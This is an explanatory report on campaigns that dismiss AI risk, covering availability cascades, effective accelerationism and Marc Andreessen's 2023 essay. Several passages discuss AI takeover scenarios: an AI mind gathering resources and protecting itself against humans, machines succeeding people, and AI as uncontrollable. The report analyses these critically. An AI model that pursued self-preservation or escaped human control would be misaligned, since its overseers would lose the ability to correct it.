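# Who campaigns to dismiss AI risk? Effective accelerationism, Marc Andreessen's essays and the Leading the Future super PAC

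## What is an availability entrepreneur, and can one play a risk down?

Since 2022 some writers, investors and political committees have campaigned against the idea that artificial intelligence is dangerous enough to need strict control. They argue that fears about AI are exaggerated, that they serve the people who voice them, or that acting on them would do more harm than AI itself. Three campaigners stand out. Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is an online movement that wants people to develop technology and AI as fast as possible. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, has made the case in essays. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. One fear they reject is that AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction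 or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, a law review article, the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1999) tried to explain why Americans had come to fear certain waste dumps and pesticides far more than the science seemed to warrant. Their account of how risk campaigns work centres on the "availability entrepreneur", someone who tries to set off a wave of public belief. In a newsletter post titled *Availability Cascades*, Andreessen called theirs the most important idea and paper he had come across in 20 years. All three of the article's main cases are scares, though, so it is not immediately clear whether an availability entrepreneur can also play a risk down.

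### From a mental shortcut to a cascade

The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. It saves effort and often works, but it can lead people to overestimate or underestimate a risk when ease of recall has little to do with how common the thing is. Someone who knows several people with AIDS will tend to overestimate how widespread the disease is, and someone who cannot think of a single case will tend to underestimate it. People also overestimate deaths from accidents and electrocution, which the media cover heavily, and underestimate deaths from heart disease, strokes and asthma.

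In a cascade, people react to one another, so a million people making the same mistake separately would not count as a cascade. Kuran and Sunstein distinguish two reasons why people might react to one another.

In an informational cascade, people adopt a belief because others seem to hold it and may know more, which is not irrational. A cascade can happen only if most people have little reliable information of their own. People must also differ in how easily others sway them, since otherwise everyone would shift at once.

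In a reputational cascade, people voice a belief, or keep silent, to win approval or avoid disapproval, even if their private opinions haven't changed. An official who thinks a chemical spill is harmless may make worried speeches about it so that nobody can call her weak on the environment. Kuran and Sunstein call it "knowledge falsification" when people misstate what they think is true, and "preference falsification" when they misstate what they want.

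Usually both are at work and each strengthens the other. Suppose one neighbour keeps his doubts to himself because he does not want to look callous. The next neighbour hears only alarm, takes it as evidence, and becomes sincerely alarmed. The combined process is an availability cascade. The more often people express a belief in public, the more plausible it seems, and so more people express it. Psychologists have found that repetition alone makes a statement seem truer, so one person repeating a claim can have a similar effect to a second person agreeing with it.

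Kuran and Sunstein's longest example is Love Canal. Between 1942 and 1953 the Hooker Chemical Company put more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste into an abandoned canal near Niagara Falls, and a neighbourhood later grew up around it. After the canal overflowed in 1976, local newspapers ran frightening stories. A resident, Lois Marie Gibbs, went door to door with a petition, developed a set speech, led the homeowners' association and once took coffins to the state capitol to keep the story in the news. Residents who could not interpret the health department's figures relied on each other, and anyone who questioned the alarming studies risked fierce criticism. In 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion over five years to clean up waste sites. Kuran and Sunstein say later studies found no abnormal health trends among the residents. They accept that readers may judge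 the evidence differently, but say that this would be a dispute about one example and not the theory.

### A cascade in numbers

In theory, even sensible people can quickly produce an informational cascade, so the crowds involved need not be gullible. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) surveys the models, and a small version of the simplest one is enough here.

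A waste dump is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. Each resident of the town gets one private clue, which is right two times in three. The residents speak in turn, and each may say only "danger" or "no danger". Everyone hears what the others say but can't see their clues.

The first two residents have said "no danger", and both truthfully reported their clues. A "no danger" clue is twice as likely to turn up if the dump is safe as if it is dangerous, so two of them make the odds 4 to 1 in favour of safety. The third resident's own clue points to danger. That halves the odds:

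2 × 2 × ½ = 2, or 2 to 1 in favour of "no danger", a probability of 2/3.

So if she wants to be right, she should say "no danger" despite her own evidence. The fourth resident learns nothing from her statement, because she would have said the same with either clue. The fourth therefore faces the same odds she did, as does every later resident, so a hundred people can end up agreeing based on only two clues.

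If the dump is dangerous, the chance that the first two clues are both misleading is 1/3 × 1/3, or one in nine. If the residents had published their clues instead of their verdicts, about two-thirds of the hundred clues would have pointed to danger, and the town would have been almost certain that the dump was dangerous.

The third resident's confidence depends partly on the assumption that the second resident reported her clue. In the version that Bikhchandani and colleagues use, a person tosses a coin if her clue exactly cancels the previous speaker's. The second statement is then weaker evidence, and the third resident's confidence in "no danger" drops to 5/9, though she still joins in. For clues of this quality, their formula gives a 5/7 chance, or about 71%, that the eventual cascade is correct. A resident who ignored everybody and followed her own clue would be right 67% of the time,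 so listening to others improves the town's accuracy by less than five percentage points.

Three features of the model matter for anyone who wants to start or stop a cascade:

- It is fragile. Suppose someone publishes one more clue of ordinary quality, and it points to danger. The public odds fall from 4 to 1 to 2 to 1, and the next resident with a private "danger" clue is at even odds. She no longer has a reason to go along.
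- Early and respected speakers count for far too much. If the others know the first speaker to be even slightly better informed than they are, the second person defers at once, and the whole town ends up relying on a single clue.
- People must have only a few things to say. If residents could state their degree of worry on a fine scale, the third would sound less sure than the second and her clue would come out. A flat verdict hides it.

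Real people fit the model only in part. Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, had subjects guess in sequence which of two urns an experimenter was drawing from, and paid them for correct guesses. Cascades formed in most of the rounds where they were possible. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, tested whether people were doing the model's calculation and found little sign of it. The rule "follow your own signal" explained their data much better. Following one's own signal helps the group because it keeps revealing private evidence. It also means that a campaigner cannot rely on informational cascades alone, which is one reason to take reputational pressure seriously. A consensus is much harder to dislodge when dissenters are punished than when it rests only on information.

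### Who counts as an availability entrepreneur

Kuran and Sunstein define availability entrepreneurs as people who understand how availability cascades work and try to exploit that understanding. They may be found in government, the media, nonprofit organisations, business or ordinary households. The definition and the passages that expand on it yield four tests.

1. The person has a working knowledge of the dynamics. An implicit grasp is enough, and nobody needs to have read the theory.
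2. The person makes an effort to fix attention on particular problems, to interpret events in a particular way, or to raise the salience of chosen information.
3. The person has an agenda, which may be selfish, altruistic or a mixture.
4. The person aims to start a chain of imitation, in which some people's expressed beliefs bring others along.

Almost everyone who takes part in politics has an agenda, but far fewer people aim to start a chain of repetition. A toxicologist who publishes a careful paper on a chemical has made information available, but she may not care whether anyone repeats it. A lobbyist who privately persuades one senator has an agenda but starts no chain. Aims are hard to observe, so the best evidence is usually a campaigner's own description of the plan. The environmental group behind a 1989 scare about Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples, said it wanted so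 many outlets to repeat the story so often that it would keep spreading on its own.

An availability entrepreneur doesn't have to succeed. The definition uses the words "attempt" and "strive", so someone whose campaign nobody notices still counts. Nor does he have to be insincere. Kuran and Sunstein think that many of these people, perhaps most, more or less believe what they say, partly because everyone else in their circles believes it too. The term describes how a person campaigns and leaves open whether the cause is good or the claim true. Someone who breaks a silence about a real danger may do a great deal of good by the same methods.

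The methods Kuran and Sunstein list for availability entrepreneurs include making anyone who questions the campaign's objectives "appear ignorant, duped, or depraved".

### Can the direction be reversed?

The definition does not require an availability entrepreneur to raise alarm. One of the article's first examples is people acting for corporations, who publicise strikingly large punitive damages awards to build support for limits on lawsuits. But that campaign is about the cost of litigation. The article's passages on playing down a physical danger are short and scattered, and several are in footnotes.

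The most general idea is the unavailability cascade, the matching process by which contrary views drop out of public discussion. As claims of danger multiply, reassurance becomes harder to find. A sceptical resident meets fewer neighbours who will admit to doubts, wonders what she has missed, and eventually joins the majority. In a footnote, Kuran and Sunstein add that the same process can reduce concern about very serious dangers, and they think the resulting errors can account for large numbers of premature deaths.

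Kuran and Sunstein also describe an availability cascade that reduces the perceived risk. If people on a campus treat women who report rape as promiscuous or as complainers, many victims will keep quiet. Others will then think rape is rarer than it is, which makes the next victim even less willing to come forward. Nobody needs to plan this cascade, so it does not show an availability entrepreneur playing a risk down.

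Kuran and Sunstein come closest to describing an availability entrepreneur who plays a risk down in their remark about oil spills. After the *Exxon Valdez* disaster of 1989, environmental groups used the spill to argue for stricter safeguards. Oil and shipping companies, which would have borne the costs, used similar tactics in response, drawing attention to "the boy who cried wolf", meaning environmentalists' earlier false alarms, and to the greener parts of their own operations. Kuran and Sunstein say that the participants in such contests understand, at least implicitly, the informational and reputational motives that drive cascades. They thus describe companies that had an agenda, had a working knowledge of cascades and made helpful facts more salient. They also come close to saying that the companies aimed to start a cascade.

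Kuran and Sunstein's general definition of an availability entrepreneur is not limited to people who raise alarm, though one of their footnotes could be read that way. The footnote, about groups with a stake in regulation, mentions availability entrepreneurs committed to "consciousness raising" about environmental threats and separately lists hospitals and insurance companies with incentives to downplay danger. The general definition seems a better guide than a passing list. This report uses "dismissal entrepreneur" for an availability entrepreneur who tries to make a risk seem small, fanciful or not worth acting on. Kuran and Sunstein do not use that label, and they document no full case of a planned campaign that talked a grave risk down.

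Such a campaign would face some handicaps. People who hear a range of risk estimates tend to dwell on the most alarming, and news organisations seeking an audience prefer stories about danger to stories about safety. A disaster that has not happened also gives people nothing to picture. This is probably why the oil companies used past false alarms, which are events with names and dates that people can remember. A campaign can also point to what people would lose by taking precautions. Widely reported evidence about the risks of X-rays and driving has changed behaviour only a little, because everyone can see what giving them up would mean.

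Distrust is the other handicap, but it weakens an informational cascade more than a reputational one. Kuran and Sunstein imagine a notoriously unscrupulous but politically powerful lobbyist who announces that there is "no danger". Listeners learn little about the danger from him and may even suspect a cover-up, but they do learn what it would be prudent to say. In a companion example, a woman who is convinced of a danger pretends to be calm because a prominent columnist who has dismissed the worry could damage her career. Enough people like her could lead a society to dismiss a grave risk that many of its members privately take seriously. A dismissal campaign could thus fail to persuade the public and still change what people with something to lose are willing to say, and an opinion poll would not necessarily show this.

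### Four claims that dismissals tend to mix

People who want others to stop worrying about a risk can be making quite different claims, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

The simplest claim is that the risk is small, and only measurement or argument about the danger itself can settle it. In the Alar case, the environmental group's figures implied that about one exposed preschool child in 4,200 would develop cancer, while the US Environmental Protection Agency put the risk at one in 111,000. Knowing who was paying whom would not have shown which estimate was right.

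A second claim is that people who warn of danger are motivated by money, attention or power. Listeners are right to consider motives, up to a point. In the waste-dump model, a resident who would say "danger" whatever her clue showed gives her neighbours no information, so they should ignore her statement. But ignoring it should leave their estimate of the danger where it was before she spoke, not lower it. Mixed motives are also normal. Kuran and Sunstein describe suicide hotlines that encourage the false belief that suicides peak at Christmas, when donors are most generous, even though their staff are sincerely trying to save lives.

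Another argument is that caution does more harm than the risk itself. Sunstein (2003) develops a scholarly version in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*. The strong precautionary principle would regulate an activity even without proof that it is likely to do significant harm. Sunstein objects that every course, including inaction, creates some risk, so a principle that forbids creating risks forbids everything. For example, if new airport security measures after the 1996 crash of TWA flight 800 made flying slower and more expensive, some travellers would drive instead, which is more dangerous. The argument can hold even when the original risk is large, but it requires an estimate of the risks of both acting and not acting. Since inaction has risks too, the argument does not by itself favour leaving things alone.

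The last claim is that regulation helps rivals or incumbents. A large firm may welcome rules that a small competitor cannot afford to follow, and a rule that binds companies in one country may shift business to companies in another. Economists have long explained some regulation by the strength of the interest groups that want it. Where the claim is true, it is a good reason to check who drafted a rule and whom it burdens. But the rule may still save lives, and who profits from the response to a danger does not change how large the danger is.

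## What does effective accelerationism claim, and how did it spread?

The founders of effective accelerationism argue mainly that caution does more harm than the risk itself. They expect machine intelligence to far exceed human intelligence, and some of them would accept a future in which it replaces people. They therefore disagree with people who fear AI mainly about whether anyone can or should steer the technology.

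### A joke name and a borrowed idea

In May 2022 a pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos began a tweet with "Introducing effective accelerationism". He later admitted it was a bit of a "shitpost", according to Nadia Asparouhova's *Tech Strikes Back* (The New Atlantis, 2024). Jezos and a handful of others had met in late-night voice chats on Twitter during the pandemic. Many of them worked for big technology companies that they found timid and bureaucratic, and they used pseudonyms to avoid trouble at work.

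The name mocks effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Many of them see an AI catastrophe as one of the most important things to prevent. "We decided to troll them a bit," Jezos said in a public conversation with Marc Andreessen in early 2023, according to an informal transcript, diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023). Another founder, known as bayeslord, described a more serious worry. He thought that a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom recommended worldwide surveillance and a world government to keep civilisation stable, and that people with such ideas were gaining money and political influence. Bostrom's argument is more conditional, asking what it would take to survive if some easily made technology could destroy civilisation.

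"Accelerationism" comes from the British philosopher Nick Land, who treated capitalism as a kind of intelligence with a direction of its own. In Andreessen's summary of Land's bleak view, the machine of technology and capital has its own goals, nobody can stop it, and it has enslaved mankind. The founders of e/acc kept Land's idea of the machine but decided that the machine was good. Older accelerationists were unimpressed. When Garry Tan, the head of the startup investor Y Combinator, protested that he was a moderate Democrat and that e/acc was nonpartisan, Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023) took this as confirmation that e/acc was merely "a centrist accelerationism".

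### The argument, step by step

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, July 2022) is the fullest early statement of the movement's ideas. It presents a "physics-first view" of e/acc in a few dozen bullet points. Put as premises, the argument is roughly as follows.

1. Matter tends to rearrange itself so as to capture more free energy (energy that can do work) and turn it into entropy (roughly, energy too spread out to be useful). Jezos and bayeslord credit this idea, called dissipative adaptation, to the physicist Jeremy England. They say the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter has adapted in this way.
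2. Life is an example, because organisms that copy themselves use up energy faster. Intelligence does the same job on a shorter timescale, by spotting patterns that help an organism obtain resources.
3. Companies and states are larger organisms made of many people. Under capitalism they compete, and resources flow to those that are useful to civilisation. Capitalism is therefore itself a form of intelligence.
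4. Adaptation needs variety. Here they cite a theorem of the biologist Ronald Fisher, which says that average fitness rises faster when fitness varies more.
5. Central control works badly. Regulators have crude models and incomplete information, corruption at the top spreads downwards, and officials suppress variety because it makes control harder.
6. So people should help the process along, and let free markets discover what to do with a new technology such as AI.

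Jezos and bayeslord describe this as following the "will of the universe". They call the end point of the process the technocapital singularity, and write of having faith in it. In an interview with Forbes, Jezos gave the more measurable goal of increasing the scale of civilisation in terms of the energy it produces and consumes.

### What the physics supports

England's idea is that matter which absorbs energy from an outside source can, under suitable conditions, settle into arrangements that are good at absorbing it and shedding it as heat. To get from there to what the whole universe favours, Jezos and bayeslord appeal to a result in statistical physics usually called the Crooks fluctuation theorem. It compares a process with the same process run backwards:

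probability of the process ÷ probability of its reversal = e^σ

Here σ is the entropy the process produces, in units of Boltzmann's constant. If σ is 10, the process is about 22,000 times likelier than its reversal. This ratio explains why ash does not turn back into wood, but it does not predict whether the wood will burn.

The premise about favoured futures needs a comparison between two different outcomes, B and C, that could follow from the same starting point. Applying the theorem to each and dividing gives

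P(B) ÷ P(C) = (probability of reversing B ÷ probability of reversing C) × e^(σ_B − σ_C)

Suppose B produces two units more entropy than C, which favours B by a factor of e², or about 7.4. Suppose also that reaching B requires crossing a large energy barrier. The barrier makes the change to B hard to undo as well as hard to start, so B's reversal might be a hundred times less likely than C's. C is then about 14 times more likely than B, even though it produces less entropy. Library books, for example, mostly stay on their shelves, although they would produce far more entropy by burning.

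So the exponential advantage holds only when other things are equal. The theorem also gives no reason to prefer markets, since a state-owned economy that burned more coal than a capitalist one would do better by the thermodynamic measure. Extending the result from molecules to companies is an analogy that may be fruitful, but the physics doesn't establish it.

Even someone who wanted civilisation to use as much energy as possible would have a reason to be careful. If civilisation could last a million years at a steady rate of energy use, a ten-year delay would reduce the total energy used by 0.001%. The delay would be worth it if it lowered the chance of an early end by more than about 0.001 percentage points. An accelerationist can reasonably reply that slowing down would not make anyone safer, or that it would bring the dangers of stagnation and tyranny. Those are claims about politics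 and engineering, which thermodynamics does not help settle.

### From "is" to "ought"

Even if the universe did favour energy-hungry civilisations, it would not follow that people should want one. A reader made this point in a comment on Jezos and bayeslord's *Notes*, with a story about a doctor who could treat your mother's cancer but declines because the will of the universe is that her nutrients return to the soil. The doctor then spends the appointment explaining the nitrogen cycle, but even if his explanation is entirely correct, it gives no reason to let her die.

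Some adherents answer that it is pointless to resist a process that will win anyway. Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* (2025) criticizes both this presentation of a technological imperative as inevitable and the movement's slogan "accelerate or die". Also, if the outcome were certain, nobody would need to help it along. Jezos and bayeslord ask people to help, so they must think human choices make a difference, and they therefore need to explain why this choice is the right one.

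Economic growth and technology have made human lives longer and less miserable, which is a better argument for accelerationism than the physics. In the 2023 conversation, Andreessen said that the main problem since the 1970s had been stagnation, and that politics turns into a fight over shares when there is too little growth. Another speaker pointed out that most of the people listening were alive because of technology. The case against central control also has some force. Officials often know less than the people they regulate, and variety lets a society find out what works. Jezos gave the example of Covid, when American states tried different policies and could learn from one another, while China committed itself to one.

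But this argument is much stronger against detailed management than against simple limits. Governments phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer without a model of the whole economy. And an accelerationist who values growth because it helps people must also care whether humanity survives.

### Would competing AIs be safe for people?

Jezos and bayeslord write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". Jezos considers himself a post-humanist and thinks intelligence must move to non-biological hardware to spread to the stars. In the *Notes*, the two compare attachment to the human form with the old belief that the Earth is the centre of the universe. They add that human intelligence would never have existed if earlier species had been scared of evolutionary "forks" from themselves. They also tell readers not to worry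 about unconscious "zombie" intelligences taking over, because conscious ones would have an evolutionary advantage. This reassurance depends on the idea that consciousness appears once intelligence passes a certain threshold, which the *Notes* posit without argument.

Many people who use the label want nothing so drastic. Tan spoke of creating as much human abundance as possible. Jezos and bayeslord have repeatedly said they support work on making AI serve human welfare, and bayeslord called such "reliability engineering" valuable. But they reject fear as the main guide to innovation.

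Their proposal for safety is a market with many competing AIs. bayeslord gave the best argument for it in the 2023 conversation. If a few companies keep very capable systems to themselves, a criminal who builds a comparable one gains an enormous advantage over an unprepared society. If capable models instead spread widely and gradually, hospitals, banks and ordinary users adapt as they go. Jezos added that millions of people experimenting with models would find better ones than 200 researchers in San Francisco could. Both arguments hold only if defenders learn fast enough and no single failure is too large to recover from.

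Fisher's theorem is less reassuring than effective accelerationists suggest. Imagine that half the AI services in a market grow by 10% a year and the other half by 30%, so that average growth is 20%. After a year the fast growers have 54% of the market, and average growth has risen to 20.8%. After ten years they have 84%. This shift happened because the services grew at different rates, but the calculation is the same whatever made the fast half grow faster. Those services may have been more useful, or their makers may have spent less on checking that they were safe. "Fitness" here means only a tendency to spread, so competition protects people only when whatever spreads best is also good for them.

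Customers can often make that happen by refusing to buy products that hurt them. They have less power over harm that falls on other people, or over a system that no longer depends on customers. Speakers in the 2023 conversation sometimes celebrated this lack of control. One called AI "inherently uncontrollable" and was delighted about it.

The founders therefore argue loudly for three of the four claims that dismissals of AI risk tend to combine. They say that caution does more harm than it prevents, that people who call for it want power, and that regulation would leave AI in the hands of a few large organisations. Verdon told Forbes that no one company should be allowed to end up controlling AI.

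Many accelerationists consider an AI takeover very unlikely, but the *Notes* do not estimate how likely it is. Where the *Notes* accept that machines may succeed humans, they deny that this would be a loss. That is a disagreement about values rather than probability, so measuring the danger could not resolve it.

Some critics blame effective altruists and effective accelerationists equally. Molly White, who writes about the technology industry, argues in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* that both groups assume super-powerful AI will arrive very soon, and that this assumption distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as biased algorithms and badly treated workers.

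### How the idea travelled

The founders have said that they designed e/acc to spread. Jezos described it in 2023 as a "memetic warfare weapon of positivity". He said that talented friends had become depressed about the future after reading too much about AI doom, and that he had wanted a culture in which people supported each other and built things. He later told Forbes that to create an ideology in the age of social media, "you've got to engineer it to be viral."

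Much of the engineering consisted of short labels. A "doomer" is someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe, and a "decel", short for decelerationist, is anyone who wants to slow technology down. People can use either word to dismiss someone as gloomy or obstructive without answering their argument, which makes it a little harder to voice a worry in front of them. Jezos went further and said that doomers were "instrumental to forces of evil and civilizational decline".

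Supporters also added "e/acc" to their display names. Studio Dirt quotes a Twitter user who called such tags "pronouns for tech people". The tag is easy to add and appears on every post its owner writes, but it doesn't show how much of e/acc the owner believes. Someone who wants faster approval of nuclear power stations and someone who looks forward to post-human life can use the same tag, and an onlooker will assume they support the same idea.

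Bayeslord thought that vagueness had helped in another way. The founders were too busy to write 50,000-word rebuttals of their critics, so they published some principles and hinted at the rest, which gave opponents little to attack. He also said that many people already held these beliefs but had no name for them. If he is right, part of the growth came from engineers who already agreed but had kept quiet at work, and who now discovered that others agreed too. Ending that kind of silence does some good, whatever one thinks of the movement's claims about physics.

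Well-known investors and founders brought the label to a larger audience. Asparouhova lists Andreessen, Tan, Notion's co-founder Chris Prucha, Intercom's co-founder Ciaran Lee and the science investor Jim O'Neill among those who took an interest, and some of them added the label to their profiles. Elon Musk praised Jezos's memes, and Sam Altman of OpenAI jokingly sparred with him. Andreessen named Jezos a "patron saint of techno-optimism" and published a manifesto on similar themes in October 2023.

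Effective accelerationism had prominent supporters but a modest following. The Jezos account had about 50,000 followers when Forbes wrote about it at the start of December 2023, and Studio Dirt put the figure at 67,100 that month. Some followers are critics or just curious, so these counts measure attention better than agreement. But a few dozen prominent people in Silicon Valley can matter more than a large crowd elsewhere, because founders who need money notice what investors say.

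The contempt also risked a backlash. The musician Grimes warned the founders in a Twitter discussion that they were "freaking people out" and might provoke the regulation they feared. The columnist Ezra Klein, quoted by Fortune (2023), predicted that treating so much of society with scorn would turn people against the politics of growth.

### Verdon, Extropic and the years since

On 1 December 2023, the Forbes article *Who Is BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite's 'E/Acc' Movement?* (2023) revealed that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. Reporters had matched details that Jezos let slip with public facts about Verdon, and a forensic comparison of voice recordings supported the match. Verdon confirmed his identity. He had not wanted it revealed, but he continued his campaign, appearing on Lex Fridman's podcast that month. In February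 2024, Adams and Hoffman (2024) interviewed him on their cryptocurrency podcast, Bankless, in the episode *Why e/acc Is Right with Beff Jezos (Guillaume Verdon)*. The investor Joe Lonsdale also interviewed him, and introduced e/acc as a "cultural counterforce" to people who distrust technology.

Forbes also reported that Verdon had founded Extropic, a company developing AI hardware, in 2022, the same year e/acc began. According to a summary of the article by Best of AI, Extropic had raised $14.1 million, and Verdon had used the Jezos persona to attract staff, investors and partners. He thus had a direct financial interest in the cause, since a company that sells AI hardware would suffer if governments limited how much computing people could use.

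This is a reason to check his claims, though it doesn't refute them. It is also hard to read effective accelerationism as purely a sales campaign. By his own account, Verdon quit his job in disgust, sold his car, moved in with his parents and took out a personal loan to buy $100,000 worth of processors. People who do that usually believe in the cause and also hope the company will succeed.

By 2025 people were using the label as shorthand for a wider mood in favour of deregulation. After Donald Trump won the November 2024 presidential election, the technology founder Mark Pincus named effective accelerationism in his comments on the result, and other executives welcomed the prospect of fewer rules without using the term. The movement had never offered much that a government could adopt as policy, and people with lobbyists and campaign money took over the organised political work. Verdon was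 still running Extropic in 2026. That spring the cryptocurrency arm of Andreessen Horowitz broadcast a long debate between him and Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and the firm posted it again in April as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026).

### Buterin's alternative

Accelerationists find Vitalik Buterin harder to dismiss as a decel than any other critic, because he agrees with so much of what they say. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he points to a chart of life expectancy over the past century, where both world wars are visible as dips but the overall improvement is far larger. He is uneasy about slowing down technology and thinks even a ten-year delay would do great harm.

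He disagrees with e/acc about whether people need to steer technology. He argues that air pollution fell and solar panels became cheap because people decided to work on those problems and governments paid for some of the research, not because of a self-running "techno-capital machine". He also thinks AI differs from earlier inventions because it is a new kind of mind that could overtake the human one. Almost any goal would give such a mind reasons to gather resources and protect itself, and humans might be in the way. He cites a 2022 survey in which machine learning researchers put the chance that AI would kill everyone at 5 to 10% on average.

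Competition worries him because, he writes, civilisations that gave humans a smaller role would outperform those that insisted on human control in a competitive universe. This is the same premise about adaptation as in the *Notes*, but from the point of view of the people being outcompeted. But he is as worried as any accelerationist about central power. AI could allow a political elite of 500 people to watch and control a whole country, leaving opponents no distant province in which to regroup.

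Buterin calls his proposal "d/acc", in which the d stands for defensive, decentralised or differential. He argues that people should speed up technologies that make it easier to protect than to attack, and that spread power instead of concentrating it. His examples in *d/acc: one year later* (Buterin, 2025) include open-source vaccines, cleaner indoor air and Community Notes, the system by which users of X add corrections to misleading posts. For AI, ChainCatcher (2025) reported that he also suggested making users, deployers and developers legally liable for harm, and building a "soft pause" into hardware that could cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99%.

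The pause is hard to reconcile with the rest of the proposal, because whoever controlled it would have just the kind of power that d/acc is meant to disperse. Buterin has some evidence that people would accept a delay. His followers overwhelmingly preferred delaying a dangerous technology by ten years to seeing it monopolised, whoever the monopolist was, but these were informal polls of people who follow a cryptocurrency founder. Another difficulty is that smog and ozone loss were slow problems, which people noticed and then spent decades repairing. If a superintelligent AI went wrong quickly, there might be no second attempt, and d/acc would have to work before anyone had seen the failure it was meant to prevent.

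Verdon argues that broad, competitive progress spreads power faster than any rule or technical design can concentrate it, according to a summary that the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC published after the 2026 debate. He said much the same in 2023, when he urged technologists to spread the ownership of computing hardware more widely. He and Buterin want many of the same things, including open-source software and less dependence on a few large companies, but they disagree about whether competition alone will produce them. The expense of large computers makes Verdon's case harder to accept. He conceded in 2023 that organisations with massive supercomputers had the advantage "for now", and he didn't say when they would lose it.

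## What did Marc Andreessen argue in 2023, and do the arguments hold?

Marc Andreessen shares the e/acc founders' confidence in competition, but he had a much larger audience and answered more of the arguments for caution. He helped create Mosaic, an early web browser, before he became an investor, and in 2023 he had about 1.2 million followers on Twitter. That June he published *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), a nearly 7,000-word essay in which he discussed five feared risks of AI and rejected four.

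He explained his reasons a few weeks later in *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI and How You Change the World* (2023), published in Ben Thompson's technology newsletter Stratechery. He said that a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington, Brussels and other capitals, and that the hysterics had a bigger voice there than calmer people. He felt he couldn't let that continue. He also thought technology companies had a duty to explain their work, and that the people who feared AI had never bothered to consider the case for it.

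Andreessen argues that intelligent people tend to do better at nearly everything, from staying healthy to settling conflicts, and that human intelligence produced the medicine and machinery that lifted most people out of subsistence farming. He expects AI to add to that intelligence, so that every child could have a patient tutor and every scientist a tireless assistant. Alan Jacobs, a humanities professor who published an annotated copy of the essay, agreed that living standards had risen. But he objected that intelligence had also produced weapons, and that anything looks good if you list only its successes.

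### What past panics can show

Andreessen says that every important new technology, from electric lighting to the internet, has set off a moral panic, a public fear out of proportion to the danger. He cites the Pessimists Archive, a project that collects old alarms about new inventions. He accepts that many technologies have had bad outcomes and that a panic may start from a legitimate concern, but argues that hysteria makes the real concern harder to deal with.

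This history is a good reason to give little weight to the amount of alarm about AI. But if every important technology causes a panic, harmful or not, the panic about AI doesn't show which kind AI is. The archive is also a skewed sample. Jacobs asked where it records the people who correctly predicted bad outcomes, such as the doctors who warned about leaded petrol in the 1920s.

Historical records can't include a fear of human extinction that came true, because nobody would have survived to record it. Suppose people had invented 100 technologies, each with a 3% chance of killing everyone. They would survive all of them about one time in twenty (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), and the survivors could then cite the absence of any extinction as evidence of safety. We know bicycles and radios carried no such risk because we understand how they work, but people disagree about what AI systems will do.

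### Baptists, bootleggers and investors

Andreessen's next argument, about who gains from the panic, uses the "Baptists and bootleggers" model. The economist Bruce Yandle introduced it in 1983 to explain why some regulations get passed and last. His example was laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws for religious reasons, and bootleggers supported them because their legal competitors had to shut for the day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the law, and the bootleggers had money to spend on keeping it. This could work even if the two groups never met and the Baptists were right.

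The model also helps explain the form a rule takes. A bootlegger wants legal alcohol sales banned but doesn't want people to stop drinking. So an industry's support for a regulation is a reason to check whether the rule would reduce the harm or only limit competition.

Andreessen moves the story to national Prohibition in the 1920s and applies it to AI. His Baptists are people who sincerely believe that AI could destroy humanity. His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if the government protected them from startups and open-source software, which anyone may copy and change. He thinks the bootleggers usually win. He says that after the 2008 financial crisis, reformers wanted to break up banks that were "too big to fail", but the resulting law left the same banks much larger.

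This argument had some merit. A few weeks before the essay was published, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to a US Senate committee that the government should license the most capable AI models, although he also said he did not want to hold back small companies. Fixed compliance costs favour large companies. If following a rule costs $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in annual revenue spends 0.1% of it on compliance, while a startup with $10 million in revenue spends all of it.

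Andreessen also has money at stake. According to TIME, his firm backed 18 AI startups in 2022 and at least 10 more in 2023. Yandle's model explains why rules pass, so it does not strictly cover an investor who opposes regulation, but the same kind of alliance can form against a rule. Investors who would profit from the rule's defeat can pay for the campaign, and people who sincerely believe in free markets or open-source software can make the principled case. One person can also play both roles, as Andreessen may well do. He writes that anyone who receives a salary or grants to foster AI panic is "probably a Bootlegger", and by the same standard, someone who owns shares in AI companies and campaigns to calm the panic is probably one too.

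Andreessen's financial stake doesn't always put him at odds with the public. Rules that shelter large companies hurt both startup investors like him and the public. But he can also lose money from rules that only make AI safer, so his stake doesn't show which kind of rule he is resisting. Andreessen himself writes that impugning people's motives is not enough, and that the arguments deserve an answer on their merits.

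### Does a dangerous AI have to want anything?

Andreessen's main answer to the fear of extinction is that AI is not alive. He told Thompson that billions of years of fighting and evolution wired animals for conflict, whereas AI is a tool that people build out of mathematics and code, with only what they design into it. He calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error" and says it will no more come alive than a toaster will.

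Andreessen's claim that AI doesn't want anything is a reasonable reply to anyone who assumes that an AI would crave power the way an ambitious person does. But a system is dangerous if it is good at choosing actions that lead to a result that is bad for people, whether or not it feels anything. A chess program, for example, can capture an opponent's queen without having any cravings. Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten* (2023), a reply by a fellow venture investor who admires Andreessen, singled out his line about AI not wanting anything for making a remarkable number of questionable assumptions in one short sentence.

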